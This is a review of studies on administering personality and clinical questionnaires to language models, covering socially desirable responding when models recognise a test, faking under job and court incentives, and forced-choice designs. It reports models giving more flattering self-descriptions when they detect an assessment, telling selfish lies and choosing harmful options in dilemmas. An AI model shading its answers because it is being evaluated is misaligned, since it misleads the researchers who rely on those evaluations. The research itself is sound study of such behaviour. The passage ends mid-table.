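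Average scores on Machiavellianism and narcissism don't prove malice, just as low psychopathy scores don't prove kindness. A considerate adviser could also agree that secrets are best kept. Default scores also reveal little about how a model will behave. In Lulla and colleagues' study, the seven original models scored about average for a person on psychopathy, yet they chose clearly wrongful harm in 22 per cent of dilemmas and told selfish lies about a third of the time.

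One of Speed's observations supports this. Samson, a chatbot built on a version of GPT-3.5 without the usual safeguards, scored very high on narcissism and psychopathy and zero on a measure of impression management, the habit of presenting oneself favourably. The standard GPT-3.5 scored high on impression management. Speed cautions that this could be chance, and one chatbot isn't enough to show whether removing the safeguards changed its disposition or only its willingness to give unflattering answers. A more direct test of that willingness is to give the questionnaire as part of a job application or a court assessment, where a bad answer would count against the respondent.

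Models that Lulla and colleagues trained to endorse dark statements also chose harm more often, so an unexpectedly high score is a reason to examine a model more closely. A low score is less informative, because neither 2026 intervention study started with a model that behaved badly and checked whether the questionnaire would reveal this. Researchers could test this by training a model to deceive or exploit people in ordinary tasks, with no questionnaire items in the training data, and then giving it the Short Dark Triad.

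## Do models give more flattering answers when they detect a personality test?

Most of the models tested describe themselves more favourably when they see many questionnaire items at once than when they see one at a time. Psychologists call this socially desirable responding, which means giving the answers people approve of, whether or not they are true. The usual explanation is that the model recognises the test and changes its answers to impress someone. Several models clearly can recognise a personality test. Recognition probably changed GPT-4's answers, but the results for other models are mixed, and no study described here shows that a model intends to impress anyone.

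### One question at a time, or twenty

Aadesh Salecha, Molly Ireland and colleagues report the main experiment in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2024). They divided a 100-item Big Five questionnaire from the International Personality Item Pool into batches of one to twenty items and presented each batch in a fresh context. The prompt resembled the instructions that people get, except that it asked for exactly as many numbers as there were items. The researchers averaged the scores over 30 runs.

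GPT-4's neuroticism score fell from 2.87 when it answered items one at a time to 2.02 when it answered them in batches of twenty, a drop of 1.10 human standard deviations. Its scores for extraversion, conscientiousness, openness and agreeableness rose by an average of about 0.75 points, or 1.22 standard deviations. The average shift across all five traits was 1.20 standard deviations, the figure given in the paper's abstract. A shift of that size would move an average person up to about the 88th percentile on a trait.

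For the comparison between models, Salecha and colleagues used batches of one and ten items, so these figures are not interchangeable with the 1.20.

| Model | Average shift from 1 to 10 items, in points | In human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| text-davinci-002 (a GPT-3 model) | 0.26 | 0.37 |
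| PaLM 2 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.12 | 0.18 |

Most of GPT-4's shift had therefore appeared by the time it received ten items together. Salecha and colleagues conclude that larger and newer models shift more. The two Llama models are the same size and the later one shifted five times as far, which supports the claim about newer models. But Claude 3 Opus is newer than GPT-4 and shifted much less. The table averages absolute differences, which ignore direction, so chance variation can only add to them, and Llama 2's 0.12 points may be partly noise.

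The paper dates all its experiments to between August and December 2023. Those dates can't be right for every model, because the paper lists a version of Claude 3 Opus dated 29 February 2024. The scores may still be correct, but it is unclear when the researchers tested the newer models.

They also checked several other explanations. The shift was similar in size when the items were paraphrased by hand, so it does not depend on the model having memorised the exact wording. Shuffling the items made little difference, and the shift persisted at temperatures from 0 to 1.2. Keying mattered more, as GPT-4 shifted by 1.15 standard deviations when every item was forward-keyed and by 0.54 when every item was reverse-keyed by adding negations.

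A tendency to agree more in larger batches could explain some of that difference but not all of the shift. If the effects of agreement and socially desirable responding simply add together, averaging the two versions cancels out the effect of agreement and leaves a shift of about 0.85 standard deviations. Negated statements are also harder to read, so misreading may have reduced the shift in the reverse-keyed version.

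### Can a model tell that it is taking a test?

Salecha and colleagues asked the models where the questions came from. Given five randomly chosen items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for PaLM 2 and 45 per cent for GPT-3.5.

Models that recognised the survey more often tended to shift their answers more, but not always. Claude 3 Haiku shifted less than PaLM 2 or GPT-3.5, although Claude 3's recognition rate was much higher than theirs. A correct answer to "where do these questions come from?" also shows only that a model can identify the test when asked. It doesn't show that the model recognised the test while rating the items, or that recognition affected the ratings.

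A second experiment tested this question more directly. The researchers told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five personality survey and then showed it a single item. Its scores moved in the desirable direction by about as much as when it saw five items without being told.

Even a single item may reveal what it measures. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* examined eight open-weight models, including GPT-OSS-120B and two Qwen 3 models, and found that standard questionnaire items contain explicit cues to the trait or value they measure. "Worries a lot", for instance, is plainly about worrying. When the researchers rewrote items to make the subject less obvious, the models answered items on the same subject less consistently. Recognizing the subject may therefore be part of what makes a model's answers consistent, although the rewritten items could also be poorer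 measures of that subject.

The batch experiment treats single items as the condition in which the model doesn't detect the test. If a model recognises some items on their own, the difference between its answers to one item and to twenty at a time will understate the total effect of recognition.

### What else changes in a batch?

Presenting items in a batch gives the model a clue about the test, and its earlier ratings can also influence its later ones. If its first few answers happen to be calm and friendly, it will most likely continue that way. A slight early tendency toward such answers could grow over twenty items even if the model never identified the questionnaire.

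Earlier answers cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4's answers also shifted when it was told about the survey and given only one item, with no earlier answers to follow. But naming the survey had only about the same effect as giving five items together, so earlier answers could account for some of the further shift between five items and twenty.

Naming the survey changed GPT-4's answers in the experiment, but in an ordinary batch of questions nobody names it, and GPT-4 would have to infer the purpose itself. The experiment also doesn't show why the name changed the answers. GPT-4 may have responded to it without any sense of being judged. If the phrase "Big Five personality survey" mostly appears near favourable self-descriptions in the training text, the phrase alone would make favourable ratings more likely.

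GPT-4's one-item neuroticism score of 2.87 is close to the middle of the scale, which is also where a model would score if it gave noncommittal answers to statements with little context. The score therefore may not be an honest self-description that the model abandons when it detects a test. The twenty-item batch may have drawn out a definite self-description for the first time. If so, the favourable profile comes from post-training, and single items fail to bring it out.

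### Anxiety, depression and drinking questionnaires

Clinical questionnaires provide another test, because the healthy answer is usually the flattering one. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) tested four OpenAI models, two of them reasoning models (o1 and o1-mini), on four such questionnaires in April 2025. The prompt told each model to imagine being a random member of the public. The model saw either one item per request or the whole questionnaire at once, with 100 completed trials of each.

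The table shows the average score from single items, followed by the average from the whole form. Higher scores mean more symptoms or more harmful drinking, except on the lifestyle questionnaire, where they mean healthier habits.

| Questionnaire | Population average | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (GAD-7, 0 to 21) | about 3 | 15.8 → 7.7 | 13.0 → 7.6 | 14.1 → 8.5 | 13.3 → 10.1 |
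| Depression (PHQ-9, 0 to 27) | about 3 | 17.5 → 5.6 | 13.5 → 7.3 | 14.6 → 8.7 | 13.5 → 11.2 |
| Alcohol (AUDIT, 0 to 40) | 3.8 | 2.5 → 5.2 | 3.0 → 2.7 | 13.1 → 10.3 | 11.7 → 7.2 |
| Lifestyle (FANTASTIC, up to 100) | 73.9 | 61.6 → 75.2 | 64.4 → 72.6 | 60.9 → 72.8 | 59.6 → 70.8 |

In 14 of the 16 comparisons, the whole form produced a significantly more desirable score. Both exceptions concern alcohol. GPT-4o's change was no longer significant after correction for 16 comparisons, and GPT-4o mini reported more drinking on the whole form.

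O'Malley regards socially desirable responding as the simplest explanation but says the design cannot establish it. A longer prompt might instead push the model towards a more clinical style. Isolated items might also get middling answers, since the single-item ratings for anxiety and depression were at or slightly above the middle of the scale. That doesn't fit the alcohol results, where all four models' single-item scores were well below the scale's midpoint of 20. O'Malley suggests hiding the items among neutral filler, which would keep the prompt the same length and change only how obvious its purpose is.

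Giving the models the whole form may also have made them better at the task in the prompt, which was to answer as a member of the public. In 15 of the 16 comparisons in the table, the whole-form score is closer to the population average than the single-item score is. One of these is GPT-4o mini's drinking score, which ended only slightly closer, rising from 1.37 points below the average to 1.32 above it. Socially desirable responding should have lowered that score. This explanation is incomplete too, because the population averages come from particular samples and the models' anxiety and depression scores stayed far above them. But a move towards healthier answers does not by itself show that a model is trying to look good.

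GPT-4o mini shifted most on anxiety and depression, but *The Average Patient* (2026) found no comparable effect when the same model played psychiatric patients. The simulated patients reported the same breadth of symptoms whether the model saw one item per request or the whole form. Ratings also did not drift from the first item to the last, which counts against the idea that earlier answers influence later ones. Both findings can be true because breadth measures the range of symptoms, while the total score also depends on their severity. Describing a patient in the prompt may also suppress the model's usual self-description more than asking for a random member of the public does.

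### When recognition makes the answers worse

In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) tested more recent models, including GPT-5-class versions of ChatGPT. They addressed each model as a psychotherapy client and asked open questions about its early experiences, relationships and fears. Then, with the model still in that role, they gave it clinical questionnaires, either one item per turn or all at once. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini complied, while Claude repeatedly declined to treat the questionnaires as measures of any inner experience.

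The scores for two of the questionnaires are below, with the item-by-item score first. Scores on the worry questionnaire can range from 16 to 80.

| Model | Anxiety (GAD-7, 0 to 21) | Worry (PSWQ, 16 to 80) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Extended Thinking | 12 → 0 | 80 → 16 |
| ChatGPT, Standard | 7 → 0 | 47 → 16 |
| Grok 4 Expert | 7 → 0 | 27 → 16 |
| Grok 4 Fast Beta | 7 → 7 | 51 → 46 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 15 → 19 | 76 → 80 |
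| Gemini 3.0 Fast | 7 → 16 | 49 → 76 |

When ChatGPT and Grok saw a whole questionnaire at once, they often recognized it and then gave answers near the healthy end of the scale. In ChatGPT's Extended Thinking mode, the worry score was the highest possible when items came one per turn and the lowest possible when they came all together. Seeing its earlier answers probably didn't cause this drop, because the one-per-turn items in this study were part of a continuing conversation, so the model could see those answers in both formats.

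Gemini often identified the questionnaires too, but continued to report many symptoms. Both versions scored higher on the whole forms in the table. Recognising a test therefore does not lead every model to give flattering answers. Gemini may have treated the questionnaire as a continuation of its role as a troubled client. If so, it could infer from a recognisable anxiety form which symptoms such a client should have. The paper gives a single score for each combination of model and format, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

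The therapist's manner also had a large effect. In later sessions, the researchers gave the anxiety questionnaire item by item after conversations in different styles. Scores reached the human range for moderate or severe anxiety in 80 per cent of sessions with a warm therapist and 96 per cent with one who used the style of cognitive therapy. No session with a neutral therapist, or one who kept firm boundaries, produced scores in that range. The questionnaire and its format were the same throughout, so researchers measuring the effect of recognition also have to control the conversation before the test.

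### Job applications and court assessments

Psychologists study faking in people by telling them that something depends on their answers. Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, did the same with seven models: DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4.1, Gemma 3 27B, Grok 4.3, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen 2.5 72B. They used the dark-triad part of TRAIT, the scenario test by Lee and colleagues, which has about 1,000 scenarios for each of the three traits. A model's score is the percentage of scenarios in which it chose an option typical of someone high on the trait.

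The scenarios and answer options stayed the same, while the text before them described one of five situations.

| Situation | What the prompt told the model | Change from the private answers |
|---|---|---|
| Private | Nobody will judge, score or share the answers | – |
| Caring job | The answers will decide its suitability for a post at a psychological treatment centre | Lower Machiavellianism and narcissism in most models, lower psychopathy in all seven |
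| Court, before release | The answers will help a court judge its readiness for lighter custody and a return to society | Smaller and less consistent falls |
| Harsh job | The answers will decide its suitability for a senior post that involves decisions harmful to employees | Higher Machiavellianism and narcissism in most models |
| Court, after a serious incident | The answers will help decide between harsh custody and clinical treatment | Mixed |

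In private, the models scored highest on Machiavellianism and close to zero on psychopathy, so their psychopathy scores usually had little room to fall. Mistral Large 3 was an exception, with a relatively high psychopathy score that dropped substantially in both situations that rewarded a good impression. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemma 3 scored higher on psychopathy before the court that was considering release, even though a lower score would have helped them.

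All four non-private prompts announce a psychological assessment, so the model doesn't have to detect one. If being assessed were enough to produce flattering answers, dark-triad scores should have fallen under all four. Instead, the harsh-job prompt raised Machiavellianism and narcissism in most models. The models appear to have matched their answers to the kind of person the situation called for, even when those answers were less flattering.

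Popa and colleagues measured how consistent each change was by counting the scenarios in which the model switched its answer. They divided the number of switches towards the dark trait by the number away from it, after adding 0.5 to each, and converted this ratio r to a scale from −1 to 1 with (r − 1) / (r + 1). This index measures direction rather than size, so a high value doesn't mean that the model's profile changed much. If 60 of 1,000 answers switch towards the trait and 20 switch away, the index is 0.49 and the trait score rises by 4 percentage points. If only three switch towards it and one away, the index is still 0.40, but the score rises by just 0.2 points.

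In another experiment, the prompt for the harsh job explicitly instructed the model to project a ruthless profile. Most models then scored more than 70 percentage points higher on Machiavellianism and narcissism than in private. Instructing models to simulate severe psychological impairment for the court had a smaller but still substantial effect. The models could therefore produce much darker profiles than they had when the prompt only implied that such a profile would help. GPT-4.1's scores in this experiment are less reliable because between 37.4 and 61.1 per cent of its answers were missing or blocked, particularly in the court version.

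However, each situation changes both the setting and what depends on the answers. A prompt about cutting staff may make hard-headed choices more likely even if nobody is assessing the model, and one about a treatment centre may make kind choices more likely. Describing the same jobs without an assessment would show how much of the shift comes from the setting alone.

### Does the model intend to impress?

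A job applicant exaggerates because they want the job and expect a certain answer to help them get it. To attribute the same intention to a model, researchers would need evidence that its answer depends on the effect it expects the answer to have on someone. A shift towards favourable answers could also come from learned associations between certain questions and certain replies. The experiment by Popa and colleagues comes closest to testing for intention because it varies the incentive, but they do not interpret their results as intentional impression management.

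Johannes Eichstaedt, one of Salecha's co-authors, takes a similar view in the Stanford HAI interview *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025). He thinks this behaviour appeared in the models' training text and learning from people's preferences then reinforced it. Their training did not include instructions to answer personality surveys this way. In the same interview, Salecha says the behaviour is hard to trace to a particular phase of training.

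Clinical psychologists distinguish the pattern of answers from the reason for it. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) describes how major clinical inventories include scales for answers that look too good, which clinicians check before interpreting anything else. People coached for the test score higher on these scales, and the paper compares coaching to training on human preferences. The comparison is limited because a coached person usually knows that the favourable answer is false, whereas a trained model may have no other answer to hold back.

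If the favourable answer is the model's default, it should appear even when the purpose of the study is hard to see. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) reports results of this kind for prejudice. Respondents read short descriptions of people that varied in several ways at once, such as nationality, religion, job and gender, and rated, for example, how close they could imagine being to the person. Descriptions like these partly hide what a study is about, which makes people's answers less socially desirable.

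The researchers gave four such surveys to eleven base and instruction-tuned models and to about 500 people per survey. The people expressed less closeness to Muslims and to people from mainly Muslim countries. Some models did the reverse and rated people from Syria above people from Poland or Ukraine. These effects were particularly strong in tuned models and on subjects that bias tests often cover, such as gender and race. Weeber and colleagues suggest that mentioning a disadvantaged group is enough to trigger an approved response learned in post-training. Their results do not rule out that tuned models recognize the situation as a test of prejudice when a description lists someone's religion and nationality.

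In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) had two Llama 3.1 models and GPT-4.1-mini simulate 5,441 respondents to a US election survey. Adding a preamble that encouraged sincerity brought no systematic improvement either. If the models were withholding a franker answer for fear of judgement, the preamble might have led them to give it, although a respondent who wanted to impress could also ignore it.

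Two of the three models gave results closer to those of real voters when asked how "this respondent" would answer than when asked the question directly. The models may have been less inclined to treat the question as an evaluation of themselves, or the new wording may have made the task clearer, because the researchers wanted a prediction about someone else all along. Chapala and colleagues describe reduced awareness of evaluation as only one of several possible mechanisms.

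Disguising a questionnaire should reduce the part of the shift toward flattering answers that depends on the model recognising the test, as seen in ChatGPT's answers to whole clinical forms. It will do little about favourable answers that post-training has made the model's default.

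## Can a questionnaire be built that is hard to answer flatteringly?

Besides disguising a test, psychologists can remove the flattering answer by making people choose between two statements that sound equally good or equally bad. When researchers tried this on language models, telling a model to make a good impression changed its scores much less. But this format is poor at showing whether a model scores favourably on all five traits at once, which is roughly what many studies report about instruction-tuned models.

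### From rating to choosing

*An investigation of the item length in the forced-choice psychological measurement* (Bunji, Okada and Sugiyama, 2025) illustrates the difference between rating scales and forced choice with the words "depressed", "active", "rational" and "honest". A person could claim all the attractive words on a rating scale, but in the forced-choice version they can pick only the word that fits best.

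Forcing a choice between options isn't enough, because someone who wants to look good can still avoid an unflattering one such as "depressed". Test developers therefore try to group equally desirable options. They usually ask human judges to rate how desirable each option is first, which is slow and costly, and there are no consistent guidelines on how many judges to ask (Hommel, 2023).

*Decoding LLM Personality Measurement* (Li, Shi and colleagues) compared a forced-choice Big Five test with a rating scale on six models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4-9B. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) reports that the forced-choice scores in that study depended less on temperature and distinguished the models better. The rating scale may have separated the models less well because assistants' answers cluster towards its favourable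 end. Clearer differences between models are not necessarily more accurate, though. Okada and colleagues add that a respondent can still pick the more flattering option unless the options are almost equally flattering, and that earlier forced-choice tests of models often used rough scoring rules.

### How Okada and colleagues matched the statements

The questionnaire drew on 100 public Big Five statements, minus two about voting, because voting also depends on politics and on a person's country. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how desirable each statement would be as a description of an adult, from 1 (very undesirable) to 9 (very desirable). Each model rated the whole list 30 times in shuffled order, and each statement's desirability score was the average of its 60 ratings.

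Next, an optimisation program selected 30 pairs, using no statement twice. The two statements in a pair had to measure different traits, and every combination of two traits had to appear in three pairs, so each trait appears in 12. The program first made the largest gap in desirability within a pair as small as possible, then reduced the remaining gaps. The largest gap in the final set is 0.18 points and the average is 0.03. Four of the pairs are below.

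| Statement | Desirability | Paired with | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect others (high agreeableness) | 9.00 | Remain calm under pressure (low neuroticism) | 9.00 |
| Get chores done right away (high conscientiousness) | 8.07 | Make friends easily (high extraversion) | 8.07 |
| Keep in the background (low extraversion) | 4.70 | Do not like poetry (low openness) | 4.63 |
| Cut others to pieces (low agreeableness) | 1.00 | Dislike myself (high neuroticism) | 1.02 |

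The match is less exact than these decimals suggest. A tie at 9.00 may only mean that the raters had reached the top of the scale. Okada and colleagues also compared the two models' ratings of 100 adjectives with published human ratings and found a correlation of 0.95 for each model. Even a correlation that high leaves a typical error of about 31 per cent of a standard deviation. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the error is about 0.8 points, several times the largest gap in the questionnaire. People may therefore find one statement in some pairs more flattering than the other. This matters less when the respondents are models, since the pairs then need to be equally flattering by the ratings of the model answering the questionnaire.

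### How a choice becomes a trait score

The respondent rates each pair of statements on a scale from 1 (the left is much more accurate) to 7 (the right is much more accurate), where 4 means "about the same".

The simplest way to score such a test would be to give one point per pair to the trait that wins. Every respondent would then have 30 points in total and an average of six per trait, so nobody could score higher than anyone else on all five. Psychologists call such scores ipsative. Okada and colleagues instead used item response theory, which estimates the trait levels most likely to have produced a set of answers. In their model, each statement has a pull on the respondent:

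pull = strength of the statement × level of the trait

The strength is negative for a reverse-keyed statement, and a trait level of 0 is average. The answer to a pair depends on the difference:

(pull of the right statement − pull of the left statement) / √2

A negative result favours the left statement and a positive one favours the right. The model also estimates the cut-offs that divide the results into the seven possible answers.

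To see why matching matters, suppose that every strength is 1 or −1 and that a respondent is one unit above average on both agreeableness and neuroticism. "Respect others" then has a pull of 1 and "Remain calm under pressure" a pull of −1. If the respondent tries to look good by answering as someone two units more agreeable and two units less neurotic, both pulls rise by 2 and the difference between them stays the same. The second row of the table replaces "Remain calm under pressure" with "Get stressed out easily", which has a desirability of only 1.93.

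| Left statement | Right statement | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect others | Remain calm under pressure | −1.41 | −1.41 |
| Respect others | Get stressed out easily | 0 | −2.83 |

With the mismatched pair, the respondent goes from no preference to a strong one, and that single answer makes them look both kinder and calmer.

### Nine models told to look good

In December 2025, Okada and colleagues tested three sizes each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. They created 50 personas with known levels of each trait, drawn so that the traits correlated as they do in people. They described each persona with words such as "extremely" or "a bit" to mark the strength of each trait, and told the models to answer as that persona would.

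Every model answered for every persona under two instructions, one to be as honest as possible and the other to give "a really good impression". The models also rated the same 60 statements one by one on a seven-point scale, so the two formats could be compared.

Okada and colleagues measure distortion as the average change in a trait score between the two instructions, divided by the standard deviation of that change across the personas. Positive values are changes in the flattering direction. They treat values up to 0.2 as negligible and those above 0.5 as too large. They also checked how well the scores from the honest condition correlated with the traits assigned to the personas, calling a correlation of 0.50 acceptable and 0.70 strong.

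| | Rating scale | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Positive for all nine models on all five traits, and mostly above 0.5 | Smaller for every model, typically 0.5 or less and often near zero |
| Correlation with the assigned traits | Often higher | Somewhat lower, but mostly 0.50 or above |

Matching removed much of the distortion, though some models still shifted noticeably, and it modestly reduced accuracy. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the pairs because they gave only 30 answers per persona, while the rating scale gave 60.

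Distortion here is the average rise in the personas' scores divided by the standard deviation of those rises, whereas Salecha and colleagues used human standard deviations for their batches of questions. An average rise of 0.5 units gives a distortion of 2 if the standard deviation is 0.25, but only 0.5 if it is 1. A high value can therefore mean a large shift or a small but very uniform one.

Okada and colleagues measured how far a model can distort its answers when told to. Without that instruction, a model may distort them less or in a different way.

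### What matched pairs cannot measure

In the worked example, a respondent who really was two units kinder and calmer would give the same answer as the one who was pretending. This problem affects the whole questionnaire, because in each of the 30 pairs, either both statements describe the desirable end of their traits or both describe the undesirable end. A respondent who moves equally toward the desirable end of all five traits will therefore change few answers. The shifts cancel exactly only if all the statements are equally strong. In practice they differ, so the scoring model can recover some information about the respondent's overall level across the traits, but probably not much.

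Low distortion is therefore weak evidence that the models stopped favoring flattering answers. They may have favored them just as strongly in a format that barely measures this tendency.

The good correlations with the assigned traits don't settle this either. If a test captured each persona's relative strengths perfectly but missed entirely how favourable the persona was overall, its scores would still correlate with the assigned traits at about 0.74, which Okada and colleagues would call strong. That figure takes into account the correlations between traits that they built into the personas.

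Forced choice is therefore better for comparing a model's traits with each other, such as whether it is more agreeable than outgoing, than for testing whether post-training made its profile more favourable on every trait. Pairing desirable statements with undesirable ones would provide more information about the overall level, but it would also make the questionnaire easy to answer flatteringly again.

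A respondent can still favour one trait at the expense of others. The desirability ratings were for adults in general, so an applicant for a sales job could guess that "Make friends easily" is more useful there than "Get chores done right away". The models that Popa and colleagues tested adapted their answers to the job on offer. They may also be able to identify which trait a public item measures. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, GPT-4o identified an item as part of a short form of the BFI and linked it to extraversion.

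Finally, every answer in the experiment came from a model playing an assigned persona. Recovering the persona's traits shows that the questionnaire can detect them. It doesn't show that the default assistant has those traits, and the same limit applies to the characters in Rozen and colleagues' study of values. Researchers could give the same 30 pairs to a default assistant, but they would have no known profile to compare the scores with.

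### Checking the answers before reading the profile

Clinical tests use validity scales to flag answers that look too good, too bad or careless. *Before You Interpret the Profile* adapts these scales to 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but applies them to the models' confidence, not their personality. The models answered 524 items testing abilities such as learning and attention. After each answer, they chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it was correct.

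One index is the share of wrong answers that a model kept, and another is the share of right answers that it withdrew. The checks flagged four models as uninterpretable: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemma 1B and Qwen 80B Think. Qwen 80B Think kept 97.4 per cent of its wrong answers. The correlation between keeping an answer and the answer being correct averaged 0.18 in the other 16 models and −0.20 in the flagged ones. This contrast is partly circular, because three of the four were flagged in part for withdrawing right answers more often than wrong ones, which almost guarantees a negative correlation.

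These indices would be hard to transfer to personality items because they depend on knowing which answers are correct. Clinical scales avoid this problem by asking about virtues that are rare in people, but a chatbot that claims it has never lost its temper may be telling the truth. A check for identical answers throughout would transfer easily and would catch the models that answered 3 to every Machiavellianism item, but it would miss subtler problems. In a simulation, a respondent that kept 80 per cent of its answers at random passed the main checks, even though its choices carried no information.

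### Stories about pictures

The Thematic Apperception Test replaces statements with ambiguous pictures. A person makes up a story about each picture, on the theory that their own conflicts and motives will influence it. In *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests*, Dzega, Elyashar and colleagues (2026) gave seven of the pictures to 15 models that accept images, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model wrote 63 stories. Four scorers, also GPT and Claude models, rated the stories from 1 to 7 on eight dimensions, with higher scores for more mature handling of people and relationships. On 90 sample stories, their ratings correlated at 0.60 to 0.68 with those of human experts.

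The models scored highest on understanding why people act as they do, on the complexity of their characters and on a coherent sense of self (averages of 6.23 to 6.36). They scored lowest on handling aggression, self-esteem and commitment to moral standards (averages of 4.92 to 5.54). Dzega and colleagues write that the models "consistently fail" to perceive and regulate aggression. That wording is too strong, because the scores are above the middle of the scale.

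A story-writing task has no obviously flattering answer, but the scores partly measure how well a model writes. GPT-5 had the highest overall average, 6.7, and was one of the four scorers, so it may have favoured its own style. Models may have scored low on aggression because post-training taught them to avoid hostile content, or because they portray conflict badly. Dzega and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot tell these explanations apart and suggest repeating the test with the trained restrictions relaxed.

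## Do the scores reflect a trait or a habit of answering?

The answer depends on which scores a researcher compares. Scores from one instruction-tuned model playing many characters pass several of the checks that psychologists apply to trait measures. But when many models answer as themselves, their scores differ mostly because of response bias, a preference for one end of the scale or one option. Both findings are compatible with post-training making scores more agreeable and calm, because a change that all models share does not create differences between them.

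### Evidence for a trait

Serapio-García and colleagues make the most developed case that the scores measure something like a trait. The table shows how some of their tuned models' scores on the IPIP-NEO compared with their scores on the BFI across the 1,250 prompts with varied character sketches. The last column is the first minus the second, ignoring the signs of the correlations.

| Model | Average correlation, same trait on IPIP-NEO and BFI | Gap between that and correlations with other traits | Implied average correlation with other traits |
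|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

Five of the 12 tuned models and none of the six base models reached the required gap of 0.40. In the better models, then, the two questionnaires give similar results for each trait and distinguish it from the others, though not sharply. A trait in these models typically correlates at about 0.4 or more with traits it should have little to do with, whereas in people the Big Five are only weakly related.

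The scores also correlated with answers to other questionnaires in ways seen in people. In Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement, 0.73 with valuing conformity and 0.59 with valuing security.

In a further experiment, the researchers used prompts to set the traits. They described a character with trait adjectives such as "talkative" or "silent", at nine levels from extremely low to extremely high, and had each model answer the IPIP-NEO in that role. In 11 of 12 models, the average rank correlation between the requested level and the score was at least 0.80. Scores for traits that the prompt did not mention stayed fairly stable. When the prompt set all five traits to extremes at once, it controlled the scores less well in every model, but the scores of Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o still moved by at least 2.5 points on average.

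Four of the models then wrote social media posts as the same characters, and separate software estimated personality from the posts. The questionnaire scores correlated with these estimates at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in an earlier study of people. This answers the objection that the other checks only compare questionnaires with questionnaires.

But the comparison with people favors the models. Unlike the people, the models were given the same instruction about what personality to have before they filled in the form and before they wrote the post, so a model that followed it both times would produce a high correlation whatever its own tendencies were. The assigned characters also ranged from one extreme to the other, and a wider range raises a correlation. As in Okada and colleagues' experiment, the result does show that the questionnaire can detect an assigned character.

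Correlations between questionnaires have a similar weakness, because a model can learn from text which traits go together, just as it can with values. Hsu, Chou and Chen, in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, gave 14 Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models the answers of 272 real people on one psychological scale and had the models predict each person's answers on six others. The correlations between scales in the predictions followed the human pattern but were stronger, even after the human data were corrected for measurement error. A model that can do this for a stranger can presumably do it for a character in a prompt, whether or not the model has the trait itself.

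The results also depend on the kind of character. In *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 150 short sketches of the "I like to remodel homes" type and with 1,000 descriptions built from the age, sex, occupation, income and other details of people who had taken a BBC personality survey. GPT-4 reached the usual standard for internal consistency (an alpha of 0.70) on all 13 scales with the sketches, but on only four with the demographic descriptions. GPT-3.5 reached it on three with the demographic descriptions.

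Some of that drop may be harmless. Alpha depends on respondents differing in the trait, and age and income only weakly predict how talkative a person is. A model could therefore reasonably give nearly the same answers for everyone, and the remaining differences would be mostly noise, which lowers alpha. The high correlations between traits are harder to explain this way. With the sketches, both models produced Big Five scores that were much more strongly correlated than people's are. With the demographic descriptions, answers clustered on the desirable side of each trait. Both patterns suggest that the characters differed partly in how favourably the model described them overall.

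### Do the answers form five traits?

Alpha and correlations between scale scores are calculated on the assumption that the items belong in five groups. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption directly with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*.

The researchers first checked whether the models contradict themselves. They gave each model a 50-item Big Five questionnaire and compared its answers with those of about a million people who had taken the test online. They measured agree bias, which is the average score on forward-keyed items minus the average score on reverse-keyed items, after reverse-scoring the latter. Someone who describes themselves consistently gets a value near 0, and someone who answers 5 to everything gets 4. People averaged close to 0. GPT-4 had a bias of 0.6, higher than 89 per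 cent of people, which is unusual but within the human range. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had a bias of 1.5, which means they often agreed both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted.

For the second test, each model completed the BFI-2 100 times in each of several set-ups. In one, it played a different character each time and saw each item in a fresh context. In another, it played the characters but could see its earlier answers. In a third, it had no character, and the researchers fixed its first answer to get some variation. In people, the factor structure of the BFI-2 has five clean groups of items, with forward- and reverse-keyed items loading in opposite directions within each group. None of the models produced the five groups in any set-up, and only GPT-4 showed some separation by keying.

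A more formal test, confirmatory factor analysis, specifies the five groups in advance and measures how well they reproduce the correlations between items. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index, on which 0.95 or more counts as acceptable.

| Respondents | Average alpha | Fit of the five-factor model |
|---|---|---|
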